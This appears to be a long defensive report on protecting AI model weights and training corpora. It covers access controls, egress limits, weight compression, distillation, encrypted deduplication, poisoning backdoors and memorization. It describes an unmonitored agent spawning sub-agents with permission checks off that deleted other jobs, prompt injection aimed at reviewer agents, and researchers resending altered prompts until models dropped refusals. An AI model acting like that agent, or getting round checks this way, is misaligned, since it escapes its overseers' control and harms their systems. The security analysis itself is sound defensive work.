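Shah and colleagues propose interfaces for the usual steps of model development, so that few people can access the weights on their own. A researcher might submit a fine-tuning job and get back test scores, while the system reads and writes the checkpoints under its own account. Engineers can then focus on securing these interfaces.

Weights are harder to guard when researchers need to study a model's internal calculations. Their interface has to return some of the numbers from those calculations, and enough of them would reveal the weights, so the interface also has to limit how much it returns.

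RAND's catalog of security controls calls for storing weights on secure servers in a separate part of the network, rather than on employees' devices, and keeping a central inventory of the models in production. It also calls for regular backups, each of which is another copy to guard.

Access can also be limited to the time people need it, as Shah and colleagues propose. They would have a dedicated team look for unnecessary permissions and unusual activity, and would let machines run only software on an approved list. The list would stop a thief from running their own copying tool, but not from misusing an approved program that can transfer files. The paper sets out an approach rather than listing what Google has installed.

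### What Anthropic says it has in place

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A thief with one employee's account would still need to deceive or compromise a second person.

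Anthropic's 186-page risk report from August 2026 lists ten controls on weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about it. The list still includes approval by two people, approved software and security keys. It also includes hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts, limits on where in the cloud weights may be stored, and rules that reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed the caveats from the public version and did not identify the six.

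These protections are meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use new methods from that goal, and says that no leading AI developer can currently keep them out.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post about Anthropic's safety policy (the RSP), argues that weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that host them, and that Anthropic probably could not withstand corporate spies working inside those companies. Anthropic's deputy security chief responded with a note on the post. The argument is sound for readable weights on a provider's machines, because approval rules inside Anthropic cannot protect them from the provider's staff.

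In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labeling companies had obtained an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks, that nobody took any weights, and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Anthropic could not have contained the problem if the contractors had copied the weights.

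### When AI agents request and approve access

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, now do some of the work that requires access to weights. Having people approve every sensitive action could overwhelm them. At two minutes each, 1,000 requests a day would take 33 hours to review. *AI Security Priorities* warns that tired reviewers start approving requests without reading them.

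Giving the reviews to a second agent saves time but weakens the protection. Approval by two people works because they know different things and tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses one harmful request in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

of harmful requests. But if the second reviewer overlooks 80% of the requests that the first one missed, both miss

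0.1 × 0.8 = 8%,

so the second review has achieved very little.

According to the agenda, two agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, and the same malicious text may fool both. An attacker could hide an instruction in a document that the first agent reads and then passes to the second to justify its request. Two human reviewers can also share a misconception, but an attacker can't test a trick thousands of times on copies of them beforehand.

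The problem also applies to code review. In May 2025, Anthropic said it used Claude to help review routine changes to code for weights and security systems, especially in less sensitive files. If Claude also wrote a change, it may overlook the same flaws when reviewing it. The agenda advises relying on human review, limits built into hardware, or software with mathematically proven security properties, rather than mainly on one agent to check another.

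It also recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity with permissions for a single task, instead of all the rights of the person who started it. An agent that tests a checkpoint could then read that checkpoint and write a score, but do nothing else.

Even narrow permissions can become outdated while an agent works. The security organization OWASP gives the example of an agent that is allowed to make purchases and keeps buying after its user lowers the spending limit. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that OWASP recommends checking permission again before each action and letting permissions expire. The agenda also suggests letting agents act provisionally and undoing the action if a reviewer later refuses it. That could work for a change to a configuration file, but not for sending weights to an outside server.

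*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an accident involving an agent that nobody was monitoring. An employee gave the agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Neither the company's logs nor its automated monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs.

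Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletions. Copying a file would have been much less noticeable. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still does not cover all use of AI on sensitive machines.

### The size of the weights as a defense

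An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. It can slow a thief who already has full control of a server. At 1 megabyte per second, sending out 1 terabyte of weights takes

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

A thief who first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size needs 2.9 days to steal them. The limit gives the security team time to notice the theft and cut the connection, but it does not detect the theft itself.

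Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed this defense in 2024. The upload cap has to be outside the thief's control, since someone who has taken over a server can change its software settings. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* suggests enforcing the cap in hardware on the data center's external connections. *AI Security Priorities* proposes network equipment that is mathematically proven to stop any machine or agent from uploading more than a set amount. Neither measure stops someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

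In May 2025, Anthropic introduced egress limits, which restrict the data leaving its systems, and called them preliminary. *Activating ASL3 protections* singles them out from more than 100 controls as more specific to guarding weights, because many of the others were common practice elsewhere. The company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect attacks. It expected to lower the limits until it would be very difficult for a thief to send out a model unnoticed, and said it might eventually have to keep weights on isolated networks. Egress limits are also among the ten controls in its August 2026 report.

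### How small can a thief make the weights?

Developers compress models to run them quickly, so they need a format that a GPU can use with little extra work, but a thief can accept one that needs days of computing to restore the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied how much this helps a thief.

Their method divides the weights into small groups and builds a codebook of typical groups. For example, a codebook with 256 entries can represent each group of eight weights as one 8-bit number, which takes 1 bit per weight instead of 16. It then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds approximate weights from the codebooks and repairs the model with further training.

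Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to 1.15 bits per weight. They then repaired it by training it on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount in its original training. Its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam was only 1.6% lower than before compression. A model with random weights given the same repair training did no better than guessing, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights. They call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold.

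The evidence for larger models is weaker. The researchers compressed a 7-billion-parameter model to 1.52 bits per weight, and it scored 48.5% on the same exam, well below the roughly 70% that Alibaba reported for the original. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, so more training might have helped. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model could shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. They based that estimate on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not on a test of the restored model's abilities.

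If 1.15 bits per weight were enough for a model with a trillion weights, the stolen file would take up 144 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief could send it out in 1.7 days.

Brown and colleagues also estimate how long a theft takes if the thief has to hide the weights inside a model's ordinary answers, sent to customer accounts that the thief controls:

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s).

A thief who hides a model's weights in the data sent to user accounts needs T = cM/(ENs) days to steal the model, where M is the size of the model, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the data each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of that data that can carry hidden information. If 10,000 accounts each receive 10 megabytes a day and 10% of that data can carry hidden information, the thief gets 10 gigabytes a day. A 1-terabyte model then takes 100 days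 to steal, or 10 days if the thief compresses it to a tenth of its size.

If the security team has a 5% chance of noticing the theft each day, a thief who needs T days has a 0.95ᵀ chance of finishing undetected. The chance is 0.6% for 100 days and 60% for 10 days. A constant daily chance is a simplification, but it shows why a modest gain in compression, which shortens the theft, can greatly improve the thief's odds.

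Brown and colleagues tested three defenses: making weights harder to compress, making them harder to find, and marking them so that investigators can trace a stolen copy. They consider marking the most attractive because it takes few resources and the marks are fairly hard to remove. But marks help only after a theft, when the owner can no longer get the weights back.

### What traffic must the limit let through?

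A company can't set the limit below what its customers need. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text per day, roughly the size of a leading model. The limit of 1 megabyte per second in the earlier example would allow only 86 gigabytes a day. A reader of the post gave a higher estimate of 1 to 10 terabytes per data center per day, and put model sizes in the same range. Both estimates are rough guesses from public figures.

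If outgoing data is limited to 1 terabyte per day, a thief could send out a 1-terabyte model in a day, but only by blocking every customer's answers, which someone would notice. The spare capacity for busy periods is a more serious problem because a thief can use it without delaying anyone. If customers use 1 terabyte on an average day and the limit is 1.5 terabytes, the thief can send 0.5 terabytes a day and finish in two days.

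Speech, images and video require much higher limits than text. Brown and colleagues consider one group of users that receives ten pages of text, an image and 30 minutes of speech a day. The text takes up about 30 kilobytes and the speech, at 64 kilobits per second, about 14 megabytes, nearly 500 times as much.

Rinberg and colleagues propose compressing the answers before they leave the protected network, so that the company can lower the limit. The sender and receiver each run a small language model that predicts the next token, and the sender uses fewer bits for more probable tokens. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits at 90% and 10 bits at one in a thousand. With small models adapted to different topics, this reduced chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size without changing a word. For math and coding problems, first asking the large model to shorten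 its own answers reduced them to about 3% of their original size.

The table shows how long a thief would need at the resulting limits, using the entire allowance:

| Daily limit | Full model (1 TB) | Compressed model (144 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB (ordinary text) | 1 day | 3.5 hours |
| 100 GB (compressed text) | 10 days | 1.4 days |
| 30 GB (shortened and compressed text) | 33 days | 4.8 days |

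Compressing the answers roughly offsets the thief's compression of the weights. But it takes extra computation for every answer, and shortened answers may omit something the customer wanted.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the network sends the large model ten yes-or-no questions and uses the replies to revise its own answer. Only the replies, ten bits in total, have to leave the network. The method fixed 23 to 72% of the problems that the small model first got wrong on easier tests, and 7 to 38% on harder ones, so it is not ready for general use.

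An egress limit gives little protection to a small secret. A company might run a public model on its own servers with a private LoRA adapter of 10 to 200 megabytes. If its staff receive 0.7 gigabytes of answers a day, a limit at that level would let a thief take the adapter in 20 minutes to seven hours, depending on its size.

### What a model's outputs reveal about its weights

A paying customer can learn about a model without breaking in. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of production language models from the models' answers to queries through their public interfaces. Brown and colleagues note that the attack recovered the layer exactly and without training another model.

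The attack is possible because the final layer is a simple multiplication. It turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and there are many more tokens than internal numbers. Suppose a tiny model has four tokens, A to D, and gives these scores for three prompts:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Prompt 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
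| Prompt 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −2 |

In every row, C = A + B and D = 2A − B. The four scores therefore depend on only two internal numbers, which tells the attacker that the layer's size is two. The attacker can use A and B as stand-ins for those numbers and write the layer's weights as (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). These may differ from the original weights by a change of coordinates, but they produce the same scores.

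A real model with 4,096 internal numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 524 million weights in this layer, which is 7% of an 8-billion-parameter model and a far smaller share of a leading one. The earlier layers are much harder to recover because other functions, such as softmax and normalization, come between them and the output. A provider can hinder the attack by returning text without the scores. Shah and colleagues also suggest monitoring for extraction attempts and limiting how many requests each customer can make.

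### Copying behavior instead of weights

Distillation, or training another model to imitate a leading model's answers, is a more practical threat. The copy has its own weights and may have a completely different design.

| | Stolen weights | Distilled copy |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | The original model | Another model that imitates it |
| Quality | Same as the original | Usually much lower, according to Brown and colleagues |
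| What the attacker needs | A readable copy and a way to send it out | Customer accounts and a model to train |
| Do encryption and egress limits help? | Yes | No |

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. *AI-assisted annotations*, a set of study notes on the accusation, reports 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary use. If the average answer was 4 kilobytes, the 16 million answers came to 64 gigabytes. That is about 6% of the text that OpenAI is estimated to send out in a day, so no workable egress limit would have stopped them.

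Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists distillation among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company said it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case involved a model from its most capable classes, Fable and Mythos.

A distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards, because the attacker can remove refusals from the training data. But Shah and colleagues suggest that refusals could make dangerous abilities in particular harder to copy. Both can be true, because removing the refusals stops the copy from learning to refuse but does not supply the dangerous answers that the original withheld.

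Anthropic's main technical countermeasure is to reveal less about how the model reaches its answers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Since Claude Opus 4, customers have by default seen a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. With Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases the passages of 50 to 500 tokens that Fable writes between tool calls, because they are valuable training material.

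To test these defenses, Anthropic trained base models on transcripts from its service. The defenses clearly reduced the copies' gains in coding and cyberattack skills, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defenses "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them.

Anthropic expects attackers to have more reason to steal its model weights as it makes distillation harder by checking customers more carefully and revealing less of the model's reasoning.

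## How can a very large training corpus be encrypted, access-controlled and checked for tampering?

Although a training corpus takes up far more space than a model, decrypting a text corpus takes almost no compute, because training reads it slowly.

Take a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives a similar figure, 15.6 trillion, for Meta's Llama 3 models. At four bytes per token, the corpus takes up 60 terabytes. A training run that lasts 60 days and reads every token once needs

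60 × 10¹² bytes ÷ (60 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 12 megabytes per second.

At the 13.9 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid give for AES-GCM, one processor core can decrypt about 1,200 times as much and could get through the whole corpus in 72 minutes. Weights take up less space, but a GPU reads them repeatedly, while training may read each document only once.

Images and video need more. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) describes an image model trained on about 4.4 billion images over three stages, counting repeats. According to *Training Video Foundation Models with NVIDIA NeMo* (2025), video models typically train on around 100 million videos. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of 80 million videos, totaling 13.5 million hours. The table assumes a 60-day run and typical file sizes.

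| Training data | Amount read | Speed needed | Share of one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 15 trillion tokens | 60 TB | 12 MB/s | 0.1% |
| Images, 4.4 billion at 0.5 MB each | 2.2 PB | 424 MB/s | 3% |
| Video, 13.5 million hours at 1 Mbit/s | 6.1 PB | 1.2 GB/s | 8% |
| The same video at 5 Mbit/s | 30 PB | 5.9 GB/s | 42% |

Even the workload in the last row needs less than one core for decryption. Decompressing the video takes far more processor time than decrypting it, and the developer has to pay for petabytes of storage with or without encryption. The difficulties are in managing the keys and in the work developers do on the data before training.

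### Keys and random order

Developers usually divide a corpus into large files called shards. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 language models, describes a corpus of about 805 billion tokens in 806 shards. Each shard holds about a billion tokens, or 4 gigabytes at four bytes per token. If each shard has its own encryption key, the keys total 26 kilobytes, and a training program can fetch them all when it starts.

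Training works best when the program reads samples in random order, but if each 4-gigabyte shard were a single AES-GCM message, the program would have to process the whole shard before it could verify one 16-kilobyte sample. Engineers can avoid this by encrypting each shard in small chunks, each with its own nonce and tag. A 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag increase the size of a 16-kilobyte chunk by less than 0.2%.

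Small chunks take longer to decrypt per byte, but even 16-byte chunks can be decrypted at more than 30 times the speed the text corpus requires. BoringSSL's *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM*, a software update to Google's cryptography library, reports that an Intel server processor decrypts 14.2 gigabytes per second in 16-kilobyte messages and 0.39 gigabytes per second in 16-byte messages. It does not report the number of cores, but the higher speed is close to Asad and Grunseid's figure for one core.

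NIST's rules for GCM allow at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, messages under one key when the nonces are random. If each 16-kilobyte chunk is encrypted as a separate message, a 60-terabyte corpus requires about 3.7 billion messages, so a single key for the whole corpus would come close to the limit. Using a different key for each shard keeps the number of messages per key far below it.

An attacker who cannot read the chunks could still swap them or copy one over another. GCM can detect this because its tag can also cover "associated data", which stays readable but can't be changed unnoticed. If the associated data contains the shard's name and the chunk's position, a chunk in the wrong place fails the check.

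A shard's key unlocks everything in the shard, so the owner should decide which documents to group together before encrypting them. If a shard mixes a licensed newspaper archive with customer records, a job that needs only one can read both. Engineers can instead keep each source in its own shards and let the training program mix them as it reads. With the sources separated, they can also leave public data unencrypted and protect it only against tampering. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion training tokens in *Motif 3* (2026), for example, came from NVIDIA's public Nemotron datasets.

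### Finding duplicates in encrypted data

Developers remove duplicates from training data because a model is more likely to memorize repeated text, and because repeats waste computing time. Ordinary encryption hides duplicates. If two companies encrypt the same article under different keys, the ciphertexts look unrelated.

Convergent encryption solves this by deriving the key from the document:

K = H(M), C = E(K, M).

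Each document can be encrypted with a key derived from its own hash. Two owners of the same document then get the same key and the same encrypted file, so a storage provider can see that the files match and keep only one. Each owner keeps the key and can decrypt the shared copy.

The provider therefore learns which customers hold the same document. *Message-Locked Encryption and Secure Deduplication*, by Bellare, Keelveedhi and Ristenpart, explains that the provider can also test guesses. Suppose it knows the wording of a bank's standard letter but not the ten-digit account number in it. It can encrypt all 10 billion versions and look for a match. The 2013 paper on DupLESS, a later system by the same cryptographers, estimates that one processor can make up to 12,000 attempts per second. At that speed, the search takes less than 10 days on one processor, or 14 minutes on 1,000.

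Bellare and colleagues also describe an attack on a faster variant of convergent encryption, in which the owner sends a short tag with the file and the provider compares only the tags. An attacker who has a copy of a document can upload an altered version with the genuine document's tag. When an honest owner later uploads the genuine document, the provider finds a matching tag and discards the new upload. In a training corpus, this would replace a good document with a poisoned one. The original form of convergent encryption resists the attack because the provider computes the tag from the encrypted file.

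DupLESS makes guessing harder by adding a secret key held on a separate server, which document owners must contact for every document. The server limits the number of requests, for example to 2 million a week, and at that rate 10 billion guesses would take 96 years. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains about 11 billion documents of 1,000 words, so an honest company would need even longer to process it. The operator could raise the company's limit, but a thief who took over its account would get the higher limit too.

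The key server does not need to see the documents, or even their hashes. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deduplication-while-Training*, use a method that works like this with small numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 23:

1. A document's hash is 4. The owner picks a random number, 3, and sends the key server 4³ = 64, which leaves 18.
2. The server raises 18 to the power of its secret key, 5, and returns the remainder, 3.
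3. The owner undoes the random number by raising 3 to the power of 4, which gives 81 and leaves 12.

The result is the same as 4⁵, which also leaves 12. Raising to the power of 4 undoes the power of 3 because 3 × 4 = 12 and the powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps. Any other owner of the document also gets 12, whichever random number they pick. A second server can compare these tags, but it can't test guesses without the secret key. The protection fails if the two servers work together.

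Such methods have so far run only on small collections. *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models* (2024) reports 1,160 seconds for 50 owners with 2¹⁹ records each, or about 26 million records. If the time grew in proportion, 11 billion documents would take about six days, which would be acceptable before a long training run. Removing the duplicates also cut GPU time by up to 28%. Compared with this scheme, Wang and colleagues' system cut the time needed to recover when owners lose their connection by up to 93%, but they tested it on one desktop computer with about 15,000 short texts.

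All these tests looked for exact copies. On the web, the same article often appears with a different headline or date, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. Wang and colleagues say their system could use a near-duplicate detection method instead, but they did not test one.

### Filtering and leftover copies

Other preparation steps need readable text, so they don't work on text encrypted with AES. The Metis developers searched every shard for sequences of 13 items that also appeared in their test questions, since a model that has seen the questions gets misleadingly high scores. Developers also filter for quality, remove personal data and look for dangerous material.

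A developer can run these steps inside a TEE and let only statistics and newly encrypted shards leave it. Much of this work runs on ordinary processors, so it doesn't always need a confidential GPU. People still have to read samples to check that the filters work. An interface can show them a few hundred documents and record who saw them, so they don't need a key to the whole shard.

Each step also leaves copies of the data behind. Training servers cache shards on their local disks, error logs may print the document that caused a crash, and search indexes contain long passages. Anyone with the model's tokenizer can turn the numbers in a tokenized corpus back into text.

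A less obvious example is in Metis-1.6, where each shard comes with a second file that gives every token a simplified number, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. If the file stores one two-byte number per token, as its name suggests, these files total 1.6 terabytes and nearly the whole corpus could be recovered from them. Encrypting the shards but not these files would protect very little.

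A developer can keep control of copies of a training corpus by encrypting them all with data keys that are themselves encrypted with one master key. Destroying the master key then makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten ones, as long as no decrypted data or decrypted data key survives. This does not affect a model already trained on the data.

### Permissions that travel with the data

A developer has to record the terms on which it received each document in order to enforce them. A useful label for a document gives its source, its license, the permitted purposes and the date permission ends. For example, a newspaper archive might allow its text to be used to train commercial models until the end of 2027 but forbid passing it to contractors. A key broker can compare a job's stated purpose with the labels and release only the keys for data the job may use. If each combination of source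 and terms has its own key, 500 sources and four sets of terms require at most 2,000 keys.

Many developers keep text in Parquet, a file format for large tables that stores each column separately. Parquet's encryption feature can give each column its own key. A lawyer could then count documents by license without being able to read them, while a filtering program could read the text but not the authors' names. The format divides columns into pages, and each encrypted page has a tag that is used to detect tampering. The tag also covers the page's position, so an attacker can't move a page to another file undetected. A faster mode leaves out the tags on the pages that contain the data, so changes to those pages can go unnoticed.

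Parquet does not support separate keys for rows. If documents in one table have different terms, engineers can put them in separate files or encrypt individual entries before writing the table. Separate files are simpler and keep the number of keys small.

*A High-Throughput AES-GCM Implementation on GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted files for astronomical catalogs with access rules. The files open in unmodified astronomy software, much as CryptoTensors files open in ordinary Safetensors programs. The system also supports associated data, which could protect labels in a training corpus. If a document's authentication tag covers its label, nobody without the key can change "no commercial use" to "any use" unnoticed.

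Merging documents into long streams of tokens leaves no place for these labels, but engineers can keep them in a separate index that lists where each document starts and ends. At 32 bytes per document, an index for 11 billion documents takes up about 360 gigabytes, or 0.6% of the corpus. Storing the index is therefore easier than making sure that every program that splits, shuffles or rewrites the text also updates it.

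When the software merges duplicates with conflicting permissions, the merged record should keep both labels and note who issued each, so that someone can apply the right rule later. If the software keeps only the label of a website that copied an article and forbids training, the developer could not use an article that it may have licensed from the publisher. If it accepts any permission as enough, a pirate site that claims to allow everything could override the real owner.

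### Finding a changed shard with a hash tree

As with weights, AES-GCM's tags do not reveal changes made by an insider who has the key, and they do not help people who share an unencrypted dataset. Hashes can help in both cases.

A hash tree combines the hashes, or fingerprints, of many shards into a single hash called the root. In this toy example, hashes are two-digit numbers, and a pair is combined by adding 3 times the left number to 7 times the right and keeping the last two digits. Four shards have the hashes 12, 45, 70 and 31. The first pair gives 36 + 315 = 351, or 51, and the second gives 210 + 217 = 427, or 27. Combining 51 and 27 gives 153 + 189 = 342, so the root is 42.

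Now someone alters shard 3, and its hash becomes 64. A user who recomputes the tree and compares it with the published one finds:

| Part of the tree | Published | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 42 | 16 |
| Shards 1 and 2 | 51 | 51 |
| Shards 3 and 4 | 27 | 9 |
| Shard 3 | 70 | 64 |
| Shard 4 | 31 | 31 |

The roots differ, so something has changed. The left half matches, so shards 1 and 2 are unchanged. In the right half, only shard 3 differs. A real tree uses a hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash.

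For a few hundred shards, a plain list of hashes works as well as a hash tree. A tree is more useful for small chunks. The hashes for the text corpus's 3.7 billion chunks total 117 gigabytes, but a server that knows the root can check any chunk with 32 other hashes, about 1 kilobyte. The owner should sign the root and store it away from the data, because if an attacker can replace both, the altered data will pass every check.

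The Metis developers computed a hash for each shard of their corpus and a SHA-256 hash for the whole release. The technical report prints only the first eight characters of the release's hash. These are enough to identify the version but not to rule out deliberate tampering, because an attacker would need only about 4 billion attempts to produce an altered corpus with the same eight characters.

### Datasets published as web addresses

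Some datasets contain links to images or videos instead of the files themselves, and users download the files later. In 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that some of the linked domains had expired, so an attacker could buy them and serve different images to later users. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. In one of them, LAION-400M, that would be about 40,000 of roughly 400 million images.

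The same researchers studied Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its text on a predictable schedule. An attacker could make a harmful edit just before the next copy, leaving volunteers no time to undo it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites the resulting estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

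Publishing a hash with every link lets users reject files that have changed, but it also makes them reject files with harmless changes, such as an image that a website has compressed again. The same trade-off applies to LAION-BVD, which publishes 1.3 billion video addresses. These point to YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion, so an attacker could not replace the videos by buying an expired domain. But when Hochlehnert and colleagues tried to download 130 million of the videos, only about 60% of the links worked, and later users will probably find that fewer do. Research institutions can get the downloaded videos from the project after accepting its terms. Hashes are practical for this stored copy because every user receives the same files.

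### How few documents can plant a backdoor?

A matching hash shows that the data has not changed since the hash was computed, but not that the data was clean to begin with. If the corpus already contains an attacker's web pages when the developer hashes it, those pages will pass every later hash check.

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, found that an attacker needs surprisingly few documents to plant a backdoor in a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters each, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input.

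The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make larger models harder to poison.

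The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

These results do not prove that 250 documents would compromise a leading model. The largest test used 260 billion tokens, and a corpus of 15 trillion is about 58 times larger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors planted in initial training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The data used last in training may therefore deserve the strictest checks.

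Manual inspection is unlikely to find 250 poisoned documents among 11 billion, because inspectors would have to read about 30 million at random for an even chance of finding one. Removing exact duplicates would not help either, because each poisoned document was different. An automatic filter would probably catch long runs of random tokens, but a backdoor written in normal sentences would be much harder to spot.

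If a researcher finds a poisoned page, the developer can still use the hashes and labels to look up which shards contain it, which other pages came from the same source and which models trained on them. Without those records, the developer would have to suspect every model.

### Training on data from several owners

Some useful datasets belong to organizations that can't show them to each other, such as hospitals. TEEs allow them to train a model together:

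1. The owners agree on a training program, inspect its source code and record its fingerprint.
2. Each owner encrypts its data with its own key and uploads it, along with a signed hash.
3. The TEE proves through attestation that it runs the agreed program, and each owner's key broker then releases that owner's key.
4. The program decrypts the data inside the TEE, removes duplicates, applies the filters and trains the model.
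5. Only the finished model and agreed statistics leave the TEE, encrypted for the recipients the owners have chosen.

The program can read all the data together, so it can find near-duplicates and apply any filter. The main alternative is federated learning, in which each owner keeps its data, trains on its own computers and sends only changes to the model. Finding records that owners have in common then requires special protocols like those of Wang and colleagues, and the changes can reveal something about the data.

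*AI Security Priorities* lists data, weights and code among the things that confidential computing should protect. The slowdown looks tolerable at a modest scale, since protected training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13% slower in most of Asad and Grunseid's tests. But the data's owners still have to trust whoever controls the building, because someone with physical access could use an attack like TEE.fail to forge the attestation and collect every owner's key. A hospital should therefore ask where the servers are as well as what software they run.

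Secrecy also makes poisoning easier. No owner can inspect the others' records, so a dishonest participant could add a few hundred harmful ones unnoticed. The agreed program can limit each owner's share of the corpus and report how many records its filters reject, but a percentage limit would be weak protection if a fixed number of documents is enough to poison the model, however large the corpus. The signed hashes at least prevent an owner from later denying what it supplied. If investigators find a backdoor, they can ask each owner to let an auditor check its data against its signed hash.

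## What becomes of access rights once data has been trained into a model?

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on its engineering files and payroll, then lets every employee ask it questions. Ana, an engineer, cannot open the payroll folder, but if she asks the model what the head of sales earns, it may give her the right figure. The file server checks her permissions whenever she opens a file, while the model computes every answer from one set of weights trained on both kinds of file. Those weights contain no equivalent of the labels that recorded each document's terms before training.

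In the Microsoft paper *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case and conclude that companies have to treat any model fine-tuned on sensitive data as a possible source of leaks.

### How much training text can a model repeat?

A model has memorized a piece of training text if it can reproduce that text closely. To measure how much fits, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which a model can only learn by heart. They estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold

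8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 = 3.6 gigabytes.

That is a tiny share of a 60-terabyte corpus, so the model cannot memorize most of its pretraining data. But a payroll file with 100 bytes for each of 10,000 employees takes up only 1 megabyte, which is small enough to fit even in a LoRA adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a capacity of 2 bits per adapter parameter on one model, possibly an underestimate. At that rate, an adapter with 20 million parameters can memorize 5 megabytes.

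In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested how much text they could extract from four commercial models, all since replaced (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, reproducing 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. Claude complied after 258 attempts and produced 95.8% of the book. GPT-4.1 complied after 5,179 attempts but stopped at the end of the first chapter, having produced 4.0%.

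These were the best results, and most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. A famous novel probably also appears many times in a training corpus, in whole or in part, which makes memorization more likely. A salary may appear only once, so it is less likely to be memorized, but Ana needs to recover only one line of the payroll.

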